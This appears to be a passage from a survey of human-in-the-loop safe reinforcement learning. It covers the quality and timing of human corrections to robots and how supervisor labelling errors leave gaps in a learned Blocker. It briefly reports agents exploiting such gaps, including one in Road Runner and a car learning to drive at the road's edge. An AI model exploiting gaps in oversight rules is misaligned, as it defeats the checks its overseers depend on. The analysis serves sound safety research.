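The human's corrections were mediocre. They were better than the robot's own actions in only 51.8% to 69.9% of cases, where chance would give 50%. On average, a correction implied a route to the goal about 3.2 times as long as the route implied by the best action from the same state, compared with 1.9 times for actions in human demonstrations. In 30.1% of takeovers, the robot ended up further from its goal than it had been before.

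These numbers measure speed, not safety. If someone backs the robot away from a staircase, the measure counts that as lost progress, even though it was the right thing to do. The results are therefore a good reason not to copy people's corrections as if they were ideal, but weaker evidence that people are bad at preventing harm.

Teegavarapu and colleagues' method treats a human takeover as a hint about where to explore. It gives the robot a bonus for the human's actions, but keeps a separate value estimate without the bonus so that the bonus doesn't spread back to the mistakes that led to the takeover. Without this separation, a robot could learn to value those mistakes, much as the EGPO car learned to drive at the edge of the road. When a real two-armed robot had to put a bottle in a backpack's side pocket, the method succeeded in 50% of tests, and the best rival in 0%. Human control fell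 from 25.2% of training steps to 18.1%.

Supervisors who care only about safety may also be worse teachers of the task. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats each takeover as a sign that the human's action is preferable to the one the robot proposed. A learned weight sets how much that preference counts in each state. In a task where the robot arm had to press a bell from above without knocking it over sideways, the weight was largest near the bell, where a sideways approach was most likely to go wrong.

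They then compared two styles of intervention on a harder task, moving a sandbag. When the operator guided the arm back towards the desired path, their method succeeded in 68% of tests and a rival that partly imitates the corrections succeeded in 66%. When the operator only moved the arm away from unsafe regions, their method succeeded in 52% and the rival in 30%. They did not report whether the second style prevented more accidents, so the results show how much it lowered performance but not whether it improved safety.

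### Late and inconsistent timing

Even a good correction can come too late, and operators can be inconsistent about when to step in. In *GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao et al., August 2026), two operators watched 100 videos of robots failing at 52 tasks. They watched each video five times and marked the moment when they would have stepped in. More than half of the interventions differed in timing by over a third of a second between viewings. For the less consistent operator, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds, long enough for a car at 50 km/h to travel 46 metres.

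These operators had already seen each failure up to four times and had no other task. A supervisor who watches a nearly competent robot for two hours has a harder job. Liu and colleagues give fatigue and uneven reaction times as reasons to replace the human operator, but they did not measure either one in their experiments.

Inconsistent timing matters most to algorithms that learn from the moment of takeover. Zhang and colleagues give the robot a penalty of 1 for the step just before the human takes over. A late takeover can therefore penalize a robot that is already correcting itself, as with HACO. To address this, they estimate the whole range of outcomes that might follow an action, instead of only the average. The robot then samples several actions and takes the one whose worst outcomes are least bad.

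GAINS is also one of the few robot studies here that counts safety violations. In its simulator, an episode ends if the arm leaves its workspace, moves too fast or hits itself. On a box-arranging task, the final policy reached 94% success with no violations. Without the cautious choice of actions, there were on average 28 more violations during training. People decided when to intervene in these tests, but trained policies supplied the corrections, so the results don't show the effect of clumsy human steering.

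### How wrong labels become gaps in a rule

Random mistakes by a supervisor do little damage when every situation comes up often. If the supervisor blocks a dangerous move 90% of the time and a harmless one 1% of the time, a classifier with plenty of data can learn those two rates and tell the moves apart, but dangerous situations are usually rare and so provide few examples.

Suppose there are 100 kinds of danger with five labelled examples of each, the supervisor misses one example in ten at random, and the classifier goes by the majority of labels for each kind. The classifier has only a 0.9% chance of getting a particular kind wrong, but a 58% chance of getting at least one of the 100 wrong, and an agent like the one in Road Runner can exploit a single gap.

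This is why it helps to set a Blocker's threshold low. If a single block out of five is enough to forbid a move, the chance of any gap falls to 0.1%. But if the supervisor wrongly blocks 1% of harmless examples, the Blocker will also forbid about 5% of harmless kinds of move.

A low threshold helps much less against mistakes that are always in the same direction. The car needs 25 metres to stop from 20 m/s. If a supervisor in a simulator always brakes a third of a second too late, the car is 18.3 metres from the wall when braking starts, and the supervisor has labelled everything before that point "safe". A Blocker that learns this rule perfectly will brake at 18.3 metres and hit the wall at about 10 m/s. More data from the same supervisor will only increase the Blocker's confidence in the wrong distance.

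Checking labels takes much less time than collecting them. In Road Runner, Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels after hours of supervision. They reviewed whole episodes and looked for frames where the Blocker's prediction differed from the human's label. These differences can reveal a momentary lapse of attention, because the Blocker's prediction follows most of the labels on similar frames. They won't reveal a supervisor who is always late, because the Blocker will have learned to be late as well.
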